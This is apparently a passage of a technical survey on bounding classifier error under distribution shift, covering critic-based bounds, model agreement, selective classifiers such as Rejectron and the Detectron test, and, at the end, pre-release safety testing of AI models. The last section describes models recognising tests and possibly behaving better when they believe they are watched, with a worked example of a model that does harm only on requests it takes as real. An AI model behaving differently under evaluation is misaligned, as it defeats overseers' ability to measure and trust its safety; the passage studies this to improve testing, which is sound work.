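The guarantee requires the critic's discrepancy with f to be at least as large as that of the true labels, Δ(f, y\*). For the hospital, Δ(f, y\*) is 11% − 3.8% = 7.2 points. A critic that could use the type of machine would agree with f on type A and disagree on type B, giving a discrepancy of 40 points. The bound would then be the total variation bound of 43.8%, plus the sampling term. A simpler critic might reach 15 points and give a tighter valid bound. One that reached only 5 points would give a bound of 8.8% before the sampling term, which is below the actual target error of 11%.

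Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which take either the network's internal features or its logits (the final scores for each label) as input. They argue that the condition is plausible because the critic is chosen to make f fail, while the true labels aren't. The condition also requires a common labelling rule. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) drops that requirement, which brings back the joint error λ as an extra term.

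The experiments covered 11 image datasets with δ = 0.01. The table leaves out one family of training methods, discussed below.

| Method | Shifts where it did not overstate accuracy | Average gap from true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 points |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 14.9 points |
| Critic on logits, without the sampling term | 76% | 8.9 points |

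The logit version failed on about one shift in 90, close to the permitted 1%. Its bound was more than twice as far from the true error as ATC's estimate, nearly always because it was too high, which is the safe direction. At the hospital, a bound 15 points too high would be 26%, when the true error is 11%.

The omitted methods train a network to make source and target features indistinguishable. This also prevents the critic from finding a large discrepancy, whether or not the classifier is accurate. The logit bound failed on 25% of shifts with these methods, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected from the condition.

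Anyone with target labels can test the condition afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 test cases, Rosenfeld and Garg could establish it with near certainty for 56% when using features and 26% when using logits. The remaining shifts were inconclusive.

Mishra and Liu tightened the bound by discouraging the critic from disagreeing on inputs common to both distributions. The average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%, so 6.6% of bounds failed when only 1% were permitted to. Their method assumes that, where the distributions overlap, f errs no more often at the target than at the source. The hospital violates this assumption because both types of scan occur in both places, yet the error is 11% at the hospital and 3.8% at the source. In the strict form of the method, the critic could not disagree anywhere, and with large samples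 the bound would be about 3.8%.

### Agreement between models

Some methods compare several ordinary models and need no critic. Earlier work had found that when many models are tested on the same source and target, their target accuracies often fall close to a straight line when plotted against their source accuracies, after a standard transformation of the percentages. This line would predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels.

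Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. How often two models give the same answer requires no labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line, so one can fit the line to agreement and apply it to accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet collection, agreement gave a = 0.972 and b = −0.274. A model with 80% source accuracy should then have 70.7% at the target. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7%.

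Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks. Where the pattern held, the average error of the estimates was at most two percentage points. The pattern failed on wildlife photographs from new camera locations and on tissue images from new hospitals. In both cases agreement also didn't follow a line, which is a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Nobody has proved that this sign always appears. The two lines also didn't match for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

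*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a more dangerous exception, in which predictions from agreement systematically overestimate accuracy. This happens when models learn a spurious correlation, a feature that goes with the label only in the source data. Models that rely on the same feature can keep agreeing with each other when it no longer predicts the label.

Large pretrained models have a related problem because developers usually make several versions by lightly adjusting one base model, and those versions can agree too often. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the versions differ. Starting each with a different random final layer worked. Shuffling the training data or using different subsets left the models agreeing too much on target inputs, so the predicted accuracy was too high. On corrupted images, the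 average percentage error was 15% with random final layers and 37% with shuffled data. Agreement-on-the-line also held for language models built on different base models, in question answering and text classification.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

The language models in those tests, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, are now old. Later studies suggest that agreement is less informative for stronger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, more accurate models more often choose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

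A single model can also be consistently wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two families of frontier models on financial questions and varied each question in several ways. Some wrong answers stayed identical across all the variants, so any score based only on agreement would rate them as highly reliable.

Disagreement is still useful evidence of error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, this identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The measure gives no limit on the errors that remain among answers to which the second model assigns a high probability.

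Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 30% of false claims, they would both accept 9% of them if their errors were independent, and about 14% if their errors had a correlation of 0.25. Choosing models from different families helped little. In one comparison, where the models' judgements were read from their internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

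Gorbett and colleagues also obtain a guarantee without labels by asking models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If two models both accept both claims in 6 of 100 pairs, they share an error in at least those 6. They may share more, because both could accept only the false claim in a pair, which can't be distinguished from accepting only the true one without labels. No label-free method can prove a higher minimum from these answers. Across 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could certify at least 11%.

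The guarantee holds under any shift in which the pairs remain opposites, because that logical relation provides the missing information about labels. However, the guarantee is only a lower bound on errors, so it can show that a pair of models is unreliable but not that a pair is reliable.

### Calibrating on the model's own answers

Prediction sets face the same lack of labels, and pseudo-labelled calibration fills the gap with the classifier's own answers. It runs split conformal prediction on target inputs as if every answer were correct. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove how much coverage this can lose:

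1. The calibration inputs and the new input all come from Q, so the set contains the classifier's answer with probability at least 1 − α.
2. If the set contains that answer but not the true label, the classifier has erred. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − err_Q(f).
3. Target error is unknown, so the proof replaces it with a limit computed from the source and the size of the shift.

The third step needs an assumption. Label frequencies must stay the same, and the inputs within each class may move by at most a distance ρ on average. This is neither covariate shift nor label shift. It suits a new sensor that changes how every image looks without changing what the image shows. If the classifier's margin, the lead of the correct label over its closest rival, changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

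coverage ≥ 1 − α − source loss − Lρ.

The source loss counts each error as 1 and each narrowly correct answer as a fraction.

Coverage also can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, because with the paper's score each set contains either the classifier's answer or nothing. For a 98% target and an error of 11%, the hospital's coverage would be between 87% and 89%.

Siahkali and colleagues tested pseudo-labelled calibration on noisy images with a coverage target of 80%. On handwritten digits with fairly strong noise, it covered 51%, compared with 37% for ordinary source calibration. On images with 100 possible labels and mild noise, it covered only 42%, compared with 75% for source calibration. A modified version assigns random labels where the classifier is uncertain, which raises the cutoff. This version covered 76% on the digits and 93% on the 100-label images, but its prediction sets for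 the 100-label images contained 15 labels, compared with about 6 for calibration on true target labels. The theorem guarantees that the modified version covers at least as much as plain pseudo-labelling, but does not guarantee 80% coverage.

### Average accuracy and the next shift

ATC and agreement-on-the-line have been accurate on average across benchmarks. A developer who serves 50 hospitals and can send radiologists to only five needs to rank the hospitals reasonably well, and estimates that are usually within a few points may be enough for that. A bound with 15 points of slack could hide most of the differences between hospitals. Estimates can still be useful without a guarantee. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its method's distribution-free guarantee does not hold when the language changes, yet the method's calibration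 error under such changes was 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities.

A single hospital deciding whether to rely on one classifier, however, gains nothing from estimation errors that cancel out across other hospitals. In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, ATC overestimated accuracy on 71% of shifts, by an average of 8.2 points, and estimators of this kind had the largest errors where accuracy was lowest. A loose bound can be more useful to the hospital than such an estimate, if the hospital has reason to believe that the bound's condition holds.

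The record of one failure in about 90 shifts supports that condition, but it is a benchmark average. It would carry over directly to the next hospital only if that hospital were exchangeable with the benchmark shifts, most of which involve everyday objects. An explicit condition helps because people can examine it in advance, as the failures with deliberately matched features illustrate. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) takes a similar approach for language models. It derives a limit on worst-case performance from the user's assumption about how strongly unobserved variables affect the outcome.

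Adding a safety margin to an estimator doesn't turn it into a bound. Rosenfeld and Garg lowered ATC's accuracy estimates by a constant learned from the other datasets, aiming for 95% valid predictions. They got 94%, with about the same average gap as the critic's bound. But when the adjusted estimate failed, it overstated accuracy by nearly 9 points, compared with 0.1 points for the critic's bound. More unlabelled data would not have prevented these failures, because they came from the particular shifts rather than from sampling noise.

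## Classifiers that may decline to answer

The proof that rules out guarantees under arbitrary shift relies on a target made up of one misread scan, repeated over and over, and on a classifier that must always answer. If the classifier may decline, it can pass that scan to a radiologist, and an error guarantee becomes possible for every distribution of inputs. This guarantee assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same in the source and the target, and that it belongs to a class of rules the developers specify in advance. Declining every input would also prevent all errors, so a useful method has to answer reasonably often.

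### Answering only where all consistent rules agree

Suppose a scan shows disease exactly when the width of its widest shadow exceeds some unknown cut-off. In the source data, the largest such width is 9.8 mm among scans without disease, and the smallest is 10.1 mm among scans with disease. Every cut-off between these two widths fits the data, and all of them give "no disease" up to 9.8 mm and "disease" from 10.1 mm. The classifier can therefore answer in those ranges and decline for widths in between.

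Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, prove that this method is both correct and the best possible, for any class of rules:

1. The true rule makes no errors on the source data, so it is one of the rules that fit.
2. Where all the rules that fit agree, their common answer is therefore the true label.
3. Where two of them disagree, either could be the true rule. A learner that must never be wrong has to decline there, so no such learner can answer more inputs.

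The argument doesn't depend on P or Q, and it applies to each answer separately, with no failure probability. It holds even if the source and target share no inputs. For example, if the hospital's shadows all measured between 16 and 20 mm and no source shadow exceeded 15 mm, the total variation distance between source and target would be 1, but the classifier would still answer every scan correctly.

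The example of the odd and even points shows how much the class assumption helps. When the six odd points are labelled 0, the threshold rules that fit those labels disagree only at the input 0, so the method answers on five of the six even points. No threshold rule could produce the target on which every learner failed, where all even points have the label 1.

Listing all the rules that fit is rarely practical, but a learner can check a single input by adding it to the source data, first with the label 0 and then with the label 1. It declines to answer if it finds a rule that fits in each case. Balcan and colleagues turn a related search into an optimisation problem for linear rules, but leave open how to do this efficiently for neural networks. For classes without a perfect rule, they adapt the method so that the classifier answers only where all rules with a source error of at most ν agree.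 The answer is correct if the true rule is among them.

### How much the classifier declines

Under the shadow-width rules, the classifier declines a new source scan with probability at most 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. This follows from the rank argument used in conformal prediction, because a new scan falls in the gap only if it has the widest healthy shadow or the narrowest diseased one among all 1,001 scans.

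The same classifier may decline everything at the hospital. If staff read the easy scans themselves and send it only those with shadows near 10 mm, every scan it receives could fall in the gap. Balcan and colleagues measure this risk with a "disagreement coefficient". For a given r, they consider all rules that differ from the true one on at most a share r of source cases, and divide the share of target cases on which at least two of these rules disagree by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r above some small ε. With enough source data, the expected share of target cases that the classifier declines is at most the coefficient times ε, plus a failure probability δ.

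For cut-off rules, the disagreements lie in a band around the true cut-off that contains at most a fraction 2r of the source cases. If no scan is more than five times as common at the hospital as in the source, the band contains at most 10r of the hospital's scans, and the coefficient is at most 10. By the rank argument, the classifier then declines at most about 1% of the hospital's scans. The developers need this limit on the density ratio only to predict how often the classifier will answer, since its answers are correct whether or not the limit holds.

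With a slightly richer class of rules, the method can become useless even without a shift. Suppose a scan shows disease when its width lies between two unknown limits, and no source scan shows disease. The diseased range could lie in any gap between neighbouring source widths, so the rules that fit the source data agree only on widths that have already occurred, and the classifier would decline practically every new scan.

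### What unlabelled target inputs add

Unlabelled hospital scans solve this problem if the developers accept a few errors. The diseased range contains no source width, so it lies inside a single gap. With 1,000 unlabelled scans, the classifier can answer "no disease" in every gap that contains at most 10 of them and decline in the others. Wherever the diseased range lies, at most 10 of the 1,000 scans get a wrong answer. If there is no shift and the source sample also has 1,000 scans, the classifier declines only about 0.6% of the hospital's scans. If dozens of hospital scans fall in one gap, perhaps because of a new disease, the classifier declines all of them.

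Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use an example of this kind to introduce PQ learning, named after the two distributions. The learner receives n labelled source cases and n unlabelled target inputs. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h will answer. If f is the true rule, its performance depends on two rates:

rej_P = Pr[X ∉ S], where X follows P,

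err_Q = Pr[X ∈ S and h(X) ≠ f(X)], where X follows Q.

A PQ learner must achieve rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class. Its sample size and running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The error rate err_Q counts wrong answers as a share of all target cases, including those the classifier declines. If the classifier answers only a tenth of the hospital's scans, an err_Q of 2% means that one in five of its answers is wrong.

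### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class of limited VC dimension:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the source cases.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every source case, find the rival that disagrees with h on the most target inputs still in S. At the start, S contains all inputs.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the target sample, remove from S every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

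Ordinary training software can find the rival. The learner builds an artificial data set containing n + 1 copies of each source case, with h's label, and one copy of each remaining target input, with the opposite of h's label. The rival is the rule that makes the fewest errors on this data set. For 1,000 source scans, the data set has about a million entries.

The true rule f also agrees with h on every source case, so it is always a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the target inputs still in S, f would disagree with h on all of those, and the algorithm would not have stopped, so errors on the target sample are at most ε. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic uses the same idea, but their bound needs the condition that the critic disagrees with h at least as much as the true labels do. Here the condition holds because f is in the class.

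Rejectron also never declines a source case from its own sample, since every rival agrees with h on all of them. It declines few new source cases too, because the regions it can decline are limited. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and so few rivals from a simple class can't produce a large declined region that happens to miss all n source cases. If Rejectron could choose the region from a rich enough collection, it could decline many new source cases while declining none in its sample.

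For future cases, the theorem gives err_Q ≤ 2ε\* and rej_P ≤ ε\* with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8V ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and V is the VC dimension. For shadow-width rules at 95% confidence, 1,000 cases from each side guarantee only that errors stay below 59% and rejections below 30%. With 100,000 from each side, the limits are 6.3% and 3.2%. Limiting errors to 1% takes about five million.

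The limits are tighter for the target sample itself. The developers choose ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ the share declined among n new source cases is at most

(2V log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For ε = 5%, this is 44% with 1,000 cases and 0.7% with 100,000. The result holds even if an adversary who has seen h chooses the target inputs.

Without a shift, learning error shrinks roughly like V/n, much faster than the √(V/n) rate here. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs.

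They also ran a small test on handwritten letters. The training letters were all lower case, and half of each test set was unusual. The unusual half was capitals in one set and, in the other, eight misread letters, each repeated 3,000 times with invisible changes. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that decides what to decline without target inputs, handled the capitals well but misread the repeated letters. A simplified relative of Rejectron declined most of the unusual letters in both sets. It trained a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs, and declined the target inputs that this classifier could easily distinguish.

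### Why the limit on declining applies to the source

A hospital cares about how many of its own scans the classifier declines, but PQ learning limits rejections only under P. No limit could hold under every Q, because the target might consist entirely of inputs whose labels the source data leave open. The rejection rate under Q does satisfy

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV.

This follows from the same argument as the TV bound on error, because declining a case is also an event. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second limit, which is often tighter. Declined inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P make up at most Λ · rej_P of all target cases.

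Suppose 10% of the hospital's scans are of type C and the rest are split evenly between A and B. TV is then 0.45, so a classifier that declines 1% of source scans declines at most 46% of the hospital's. Type A and B scans are each at most 4.5 times as common as in the source, so the ones the classifier declines make up at most 4.5% of all the hospital's scans. Even if it also declines every type C scan, it declines at most 14.5% in total.

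Whether Rejectron declines type C scans depends on the class. If the class contains a rule that matches h on types A and B and gives the opposite answer on type C, that rule is a possible rival, so when the algorithm stops with ε = 1%, the type C scans it still answers make up at most 1% of the hospital's sample. But if type C made up only 0.8% of the sample, the classifier could answer every type C scan wrongly and still meet the guarantee.

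If the class contains only shadow-width rules, the classifier treats a type C scan like any other. Its answers are reliable if the width rule holds for the third machine, but the source data can't confirm that it does.

Declined scans may also come mainly from one group of patients, such as those in the district served by the third machine. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven rejection can itself do harm, and that collecting more varied training data is then preferable, even if it costs more.

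### Accepting or rejecting the whole target

Instead of sorting individual scans, a learner can decide whether its classifier is fit for the hospital at all. Testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, uses the same data as PQ learning. As Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) define it in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, the learner either rejects the target sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions must hold:

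- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if P and Q have the same distribution of inputs, the learner accepts.

Acceptance certifies a limit on the classifier's error over all the hospital's scans, and the classifier declines none of them. As in PQ learning, this guarantee assumes that the true rule is in the class. If no rule in the class is perfect, the limit must also include the joint error λ.

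A rejection is much less informative, because completeness guarantees nothing for targets that differ even slightly from the source. A learner may reject a hospital where its classifier would have made no mistakes. Goel, Shetty and colleagues point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) that earlier efficient algorithms could reject a target whose TV distance from the source was far below ε. They designed learners that must accept any shift whose TV distance is at most a constant multiple of ε, for training distributions such as the Gaussian.

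### From rejecting a sample to declining single cases

A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner. The TDS learner measures the share of target inputs that the PQ classifier would decline, accepts if that share is about ε or less, and then answers every input. Its target error is at most the share of inputs the PQ classifier would have answered wrongly plus the share it would have declined, or about 2ε.

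The other direction is harder, because a TDS learner that rejects the hospital's sample doesn't identify the scans responsible. Klivans and colleagues proved in May 2026 that an algorithm can nevertheless extract this information, for any class of yes-or-no rules and without assumptions about P or Q:

1. Run the TDS learner. If it is very likely to accept, use its classifier and decline nothing.
2. Otherwise, the learner behaves differently on a sample of m target inputs than on m source inputs, which it nearly always accepts. Replace the source inputs with target inputs one at a time. The probability of acceptance falls by a fixed amount over the m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by an amount of order 1/m.
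3. Fix the other m − 1 inputs at that point. The learner's decision now depends on a single input, and it tells source from target slightly better than chance.
4. Use this weak test to divide the inputs into regions, and run the TDS learner again within each one. Continue until, in every region, the learner accepts, nearly all the probability comes from the target, or nearly all of it comes from the source.
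5. Use the learner's classifier where it accepts. Decline the regions that are almost purely target. In regions that are almost purely source, give any answer, since few target cases fall there.

The regions where the classifier declines to answer contain few source cases. Its error and rejection rates are both at most a constant times ε, and the procedure calls the TDS learner a polynomial number of times. PQ and TDS learning are therefore computationally equivalent when P can be any distribution.

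Standard boosting methods, which also combine many weak tests into a strong one, would not work here. They reweight the data after each test, so if the TDS learner accepted the reweighted data, its classifier would be accurate for the reweighted distribution rather than the actual target distribution. Dividing the inputs into regions avoids this problem because it leaves the distribution within each region unchanged.

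### Halfspaces are hard

The equivalence also transfers hardness results. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, had shown that PQ learning is as hard as "reliable" learning, where a learner must make almost no false positives while finding nearly as many true positives as the best rule in the class with no false positives. Even simple classes appear to be hard in this setting.

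A halfspace is a rule that answers "disease" when a weighted sum of the measurements exceeds a threshold. Efficient algorithms for learning halfspaces without a shift have long existed. Klivans and colleagues conclude that TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε, for arbitrary P, is at least as hard as learning, without a shift, rules that require on the order of 1/ε weighted sums to all exceed their thresholds. They call finding an efficient algorithm for even two sums a long-standing open problem. Under cryptographic assumptions, learning rules with many sums takes far more than polynomial time.

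The difficulty remains even if every input lies a reasonable distance from the boundary between the labels, as with conjunctions, which are rules such as "disease if findings 1, 4 and 9 are all present". An efficient TDS learner for conjunctions would solve another open problem, learning rules that combine several conjunctions with "or".

These results concern computing time rather than the amount of data needed. Rejectron needs only a moderate number of cases for halfspaces, but in each round it must find the best rule for an artificial data set. There may be no rule that fits this data set perfectly, and finding the best one can take an infeasible amount of time.

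### Asking for labels before deployment

Klivans and colleagues avoid the problem for halfspaces by letting the learner ask for the label of any input it chooses before it sees the target. Suppose the true label (+1 or −1) is the sign of w · x, where w is an unknown direction and both w and x have length 1. The learner asks for the labels of many random points, multiplies each point by its label and averages the results to get an estimate ŵ of w. With enough queries, ŵ lies within γ/3 of w for a chosen margin γ. The learner answers only if |ŵ · x| is at least 2γ/3, since the error in ŵ is then too small to change the sign.

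If nearly all the source inputs lie close to the boundary, this classifier declines to answer on nearly every input. The algorithm therefore changes the coordinates so that a reasonable fraction of the inputs has a margin, handles those, and repeats this on the rest until at most a fraction ε remains. It runs in polynomial time for any P and Q. With high probability, every answer it gives is correct, as with the method of agreeing rules, so its guarantee doesn't depend on unlabelled target inputs.

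The queries may be hard to answer in practice. The random points needn't resemble real cases, so a radiologist might have to diagnose artificial images with no meaningful diagnosis. With ten measurements per scan, the algorithm's formula also requires millions of queries in each round.

### Filtering the target sample

Developers can also make assumptions about P to avoid the hardness results. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient PQ learners for distributions such as the Gaussian. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extended this to more kinds of rule. Their theorem requires that, under P, simple polynomials of the inputs rarely take values far above their average. It also requires each rule in the class to lie between two such polynomials with a small average gap between them. The target inputs can have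 any distribution.

The algorithm trains a classifier on the source cases. Then, separately for the inputs that the classifier labels "disease" and those it labels "no disease", it looks for a polynomial whose average size is much larger on the target inputs than on the source inputs. If it finds one, it declines the inputs where the polynomial exceeds a threshold, and it repeats the search until no such polynomial remains. The threshold ensures that every declined region is at least R times as common under Q as under P, so the declined regions together contain at most about 1/R of source cases.

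The developers choose the permitted rejection rate η, which sets R to 1/η. The error among accepted target cases, again as a share of all target cases, is then at most

λ_Q + (λ_P + lowest source error in the class) / η + ε,

where λ_P and λ_Q are the source and target errors of the rule that attains the joint error λ. If a perfect rule exists, only ε remains, and a low rejection rate costs only computing time and data.

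Without a perfect rule, the error limit rises steeply as the classifier is allowed to decline fewer cases. If λ_P, λ_Q and the lowest source error are all 0.1%, the limit, ignoring ε, is 1.1% when the classifier may decline 20% of source cases, 4.1% when it may decline 5%, and 20.1% when it may decline 1%. If those three values are all 2%, the limit is 42% even when the classifier may decline 10% of source cases.

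A classifier that may decline to answer cannot always keep both its error and rejection rates low. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule errs on 2% of cases in both the training and target distributions, no learner can guarantee that both rates will be below 5%.

### A test for harmful shift

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted Rejectron into a test for classifiers already in use. By harmful shift they mean one that may make the classifier less accurate. The test, called the Detectron, works as follows:

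1. Train a new classifier to fit the source labels and to disagree with the deployed classifier on a small sample of target inputs.
2. Set aside the inputs on which it disagrees, and train another classifier on the rest, up to a maximum of five.
3. Record the share of target inputs on which any of them disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out source inputs in place of the target inputs. Raise an alarm if the share for the target is higher than in 95% of these runs.

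Rejectron's million-entry data set would be impractical for large neural networks. The Detectron instead gives each target input a small weight, so that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than fitting one more source case.

The table shows how often the test detected real shifts when its false-alarm rate was 5%. This variant of the test compares how uncertain the combined predictions are instead of counting disagreements. "Best rival" is the highest detection rate among seven other methods.

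| Shift | Detectron, 10 cases | Best rival, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Best rival, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a photograph collection | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

The test could give a useful early warning, since ten unlabelled slides were almost always enough to detect the change of hospital. But the absence of an alarm provides no guarantee, and with ten photographs the test missed the shift about two times out of three. Its 5% level limits false alarms, whereas soundness in TDS learning limits false acceptances, which matter more to a hospital deciding whether to trust a classifier. An alarm also doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, because the new classifiers may disagree with the deployed one on scans that the deployed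 one classifies correctly.

### When the labelling rule changes

All these methods assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that detects illegal images, where a change in the law would break this assumption. Ginsberg and colleagues note that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that can be identified without labels from deployment.

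The hospital's new definition of disease breaks the assumption. Suppose the source scans include many with only minor findings, all labelled "no disease". Every rule that fits the source data then labels similar scans "no disease", so the method of agreeing rules gives that answer instead of declining. Rejectron never compares its classifier with the new definition, because that definition contradicts the source labels. The change can raise the λ_Q term in the filtering algorithm's error limit by up to five percentage points, but no one can measure λ_Q without target labels.

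If the hospital's scans have the same distribution as the source scans, completeness requires a TDS learner to accept them with probability at least 1 − δ, even though its classifier may give the wrong answer for every scan with only minor findings.

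## Release tests of AI models, and what labels after release add

Developers test an AI model before release on hundreds or thousands of prompts and count how often it does something harmful. Most publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. The test prompts are a sample from P, but a claim that the model is safe to release is about Q, the requests it will get from users. The developer therefore has the same problem as the hospital, with harmful responses in place of wrong diagnoses.

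Kaur sets three conditions for a claim that goes beyond the test. The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from chance. Its prompts have to represent the requests the model will get in deployment. Good behaviour on those prompts also has to reflect a general property of the model, because a model may have learned to refuse one wording of a request and still comply with a paraphrase. Adding prompts of the same kind helps only with the first condition.

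### How many trials a rare harm needs

If each prompt independently has probability p of producing harm, the probability that n prompts produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses Kaur's figures. The second column gives the number of prompts needed to reduce this probability to 5%. The other two columns give the probability for AdvBench, a widely cited collection of 520 adversarial prompts, and for the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts.

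| True harm rate | Prompts needed | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm | Chance that 2,100 prompts show no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

If a model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench, the binomial bound limits its harm rate to 0.57% with 95% confidence, or about one response in 174. A service that answers ten million requests a day could stay within that limit and still give more than 50,000 harmful responses a day.

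Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

These calculations assume independent trials, but the writers of benchmarks often produce many prompts from one template. If each template has m variants and the results within a template have correlation ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

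n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 150.

All of these figures describe P. To see how far P was from ordinary use, Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts from the same benchmark had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and about 0.06 to the real requests. Real attacks, which the comparison doesn't cover, may look more like the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to check.

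### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may notice that test prompts differ from real requests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, an ability developers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic withheld the full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often written that it was in a test, had probably recognised other tests without writing so, and might therefore behave differently in real situations of that kind.

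Evaluation awareness has since become more common. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Tests and real use also appear to be largely distinguishable from the model's internal representations, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. According to Forkast, the safety research group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

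A model's awareness that it is being tested invalidates the test only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model does harm on one in every 1,000 requests that it takes to be real, never does harm on requests that it takes to be tests, and recognises 99% of test prompts. Its harm rate in the test is then one in 100,000. A test of 2,995 prompts, which would normally have a 95% chance of detecting a harm rate of one in 1,000, now has only a 3% chance of producing any harm. Only about 30 of the prompts test the behaviour that users will meet. Even if the developers knew which 30, seeing no harm on them would show only that the rate is below 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

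If a model recognises a share a of test prompts in this way, the test needs 1/(1 − a) times as many prompts. For a = 41.1% the factor would be 1.7, so partial recognition would be manageable if someone could measure it reliably. But counting the cases in which a model mentions the test may greatly underestimate a. If the model recognises every test, no number of prompts is enough. This is a covariate shift without overlap: the model is the same before and after release, but inputs that it does not recognise as tests are missing from P, just as type C scans were missing from the calibration data.

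Running several different tests may not help either. If a model behaves well in all of them because of a single judgement that it is being tested, the results are far from independent. Kaur points out that together they can't provide more information about the model's safety than that judgement allows.

Skilled red-teamers, who adapt their attacks to the model's answers, learn more from each attempt but face the same difficulty. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Developers can estimate the 90% by running the campaign on a reference model known to be dangerous. But if the new model detects the campaign and the reference model does not, the figure for the new model may be much lower. If it is 20%, a failed campaign reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.1.

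### Guardrails after a change in traffic

Developers can also add a guardrail that passes on a model's answer only if a confidence score is high enough. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) certified such guardrails and then changed the traffic. The certificate was for a precision of at least 90%, with 90% confidence, where precision is the share of passed-on answers that are correct.

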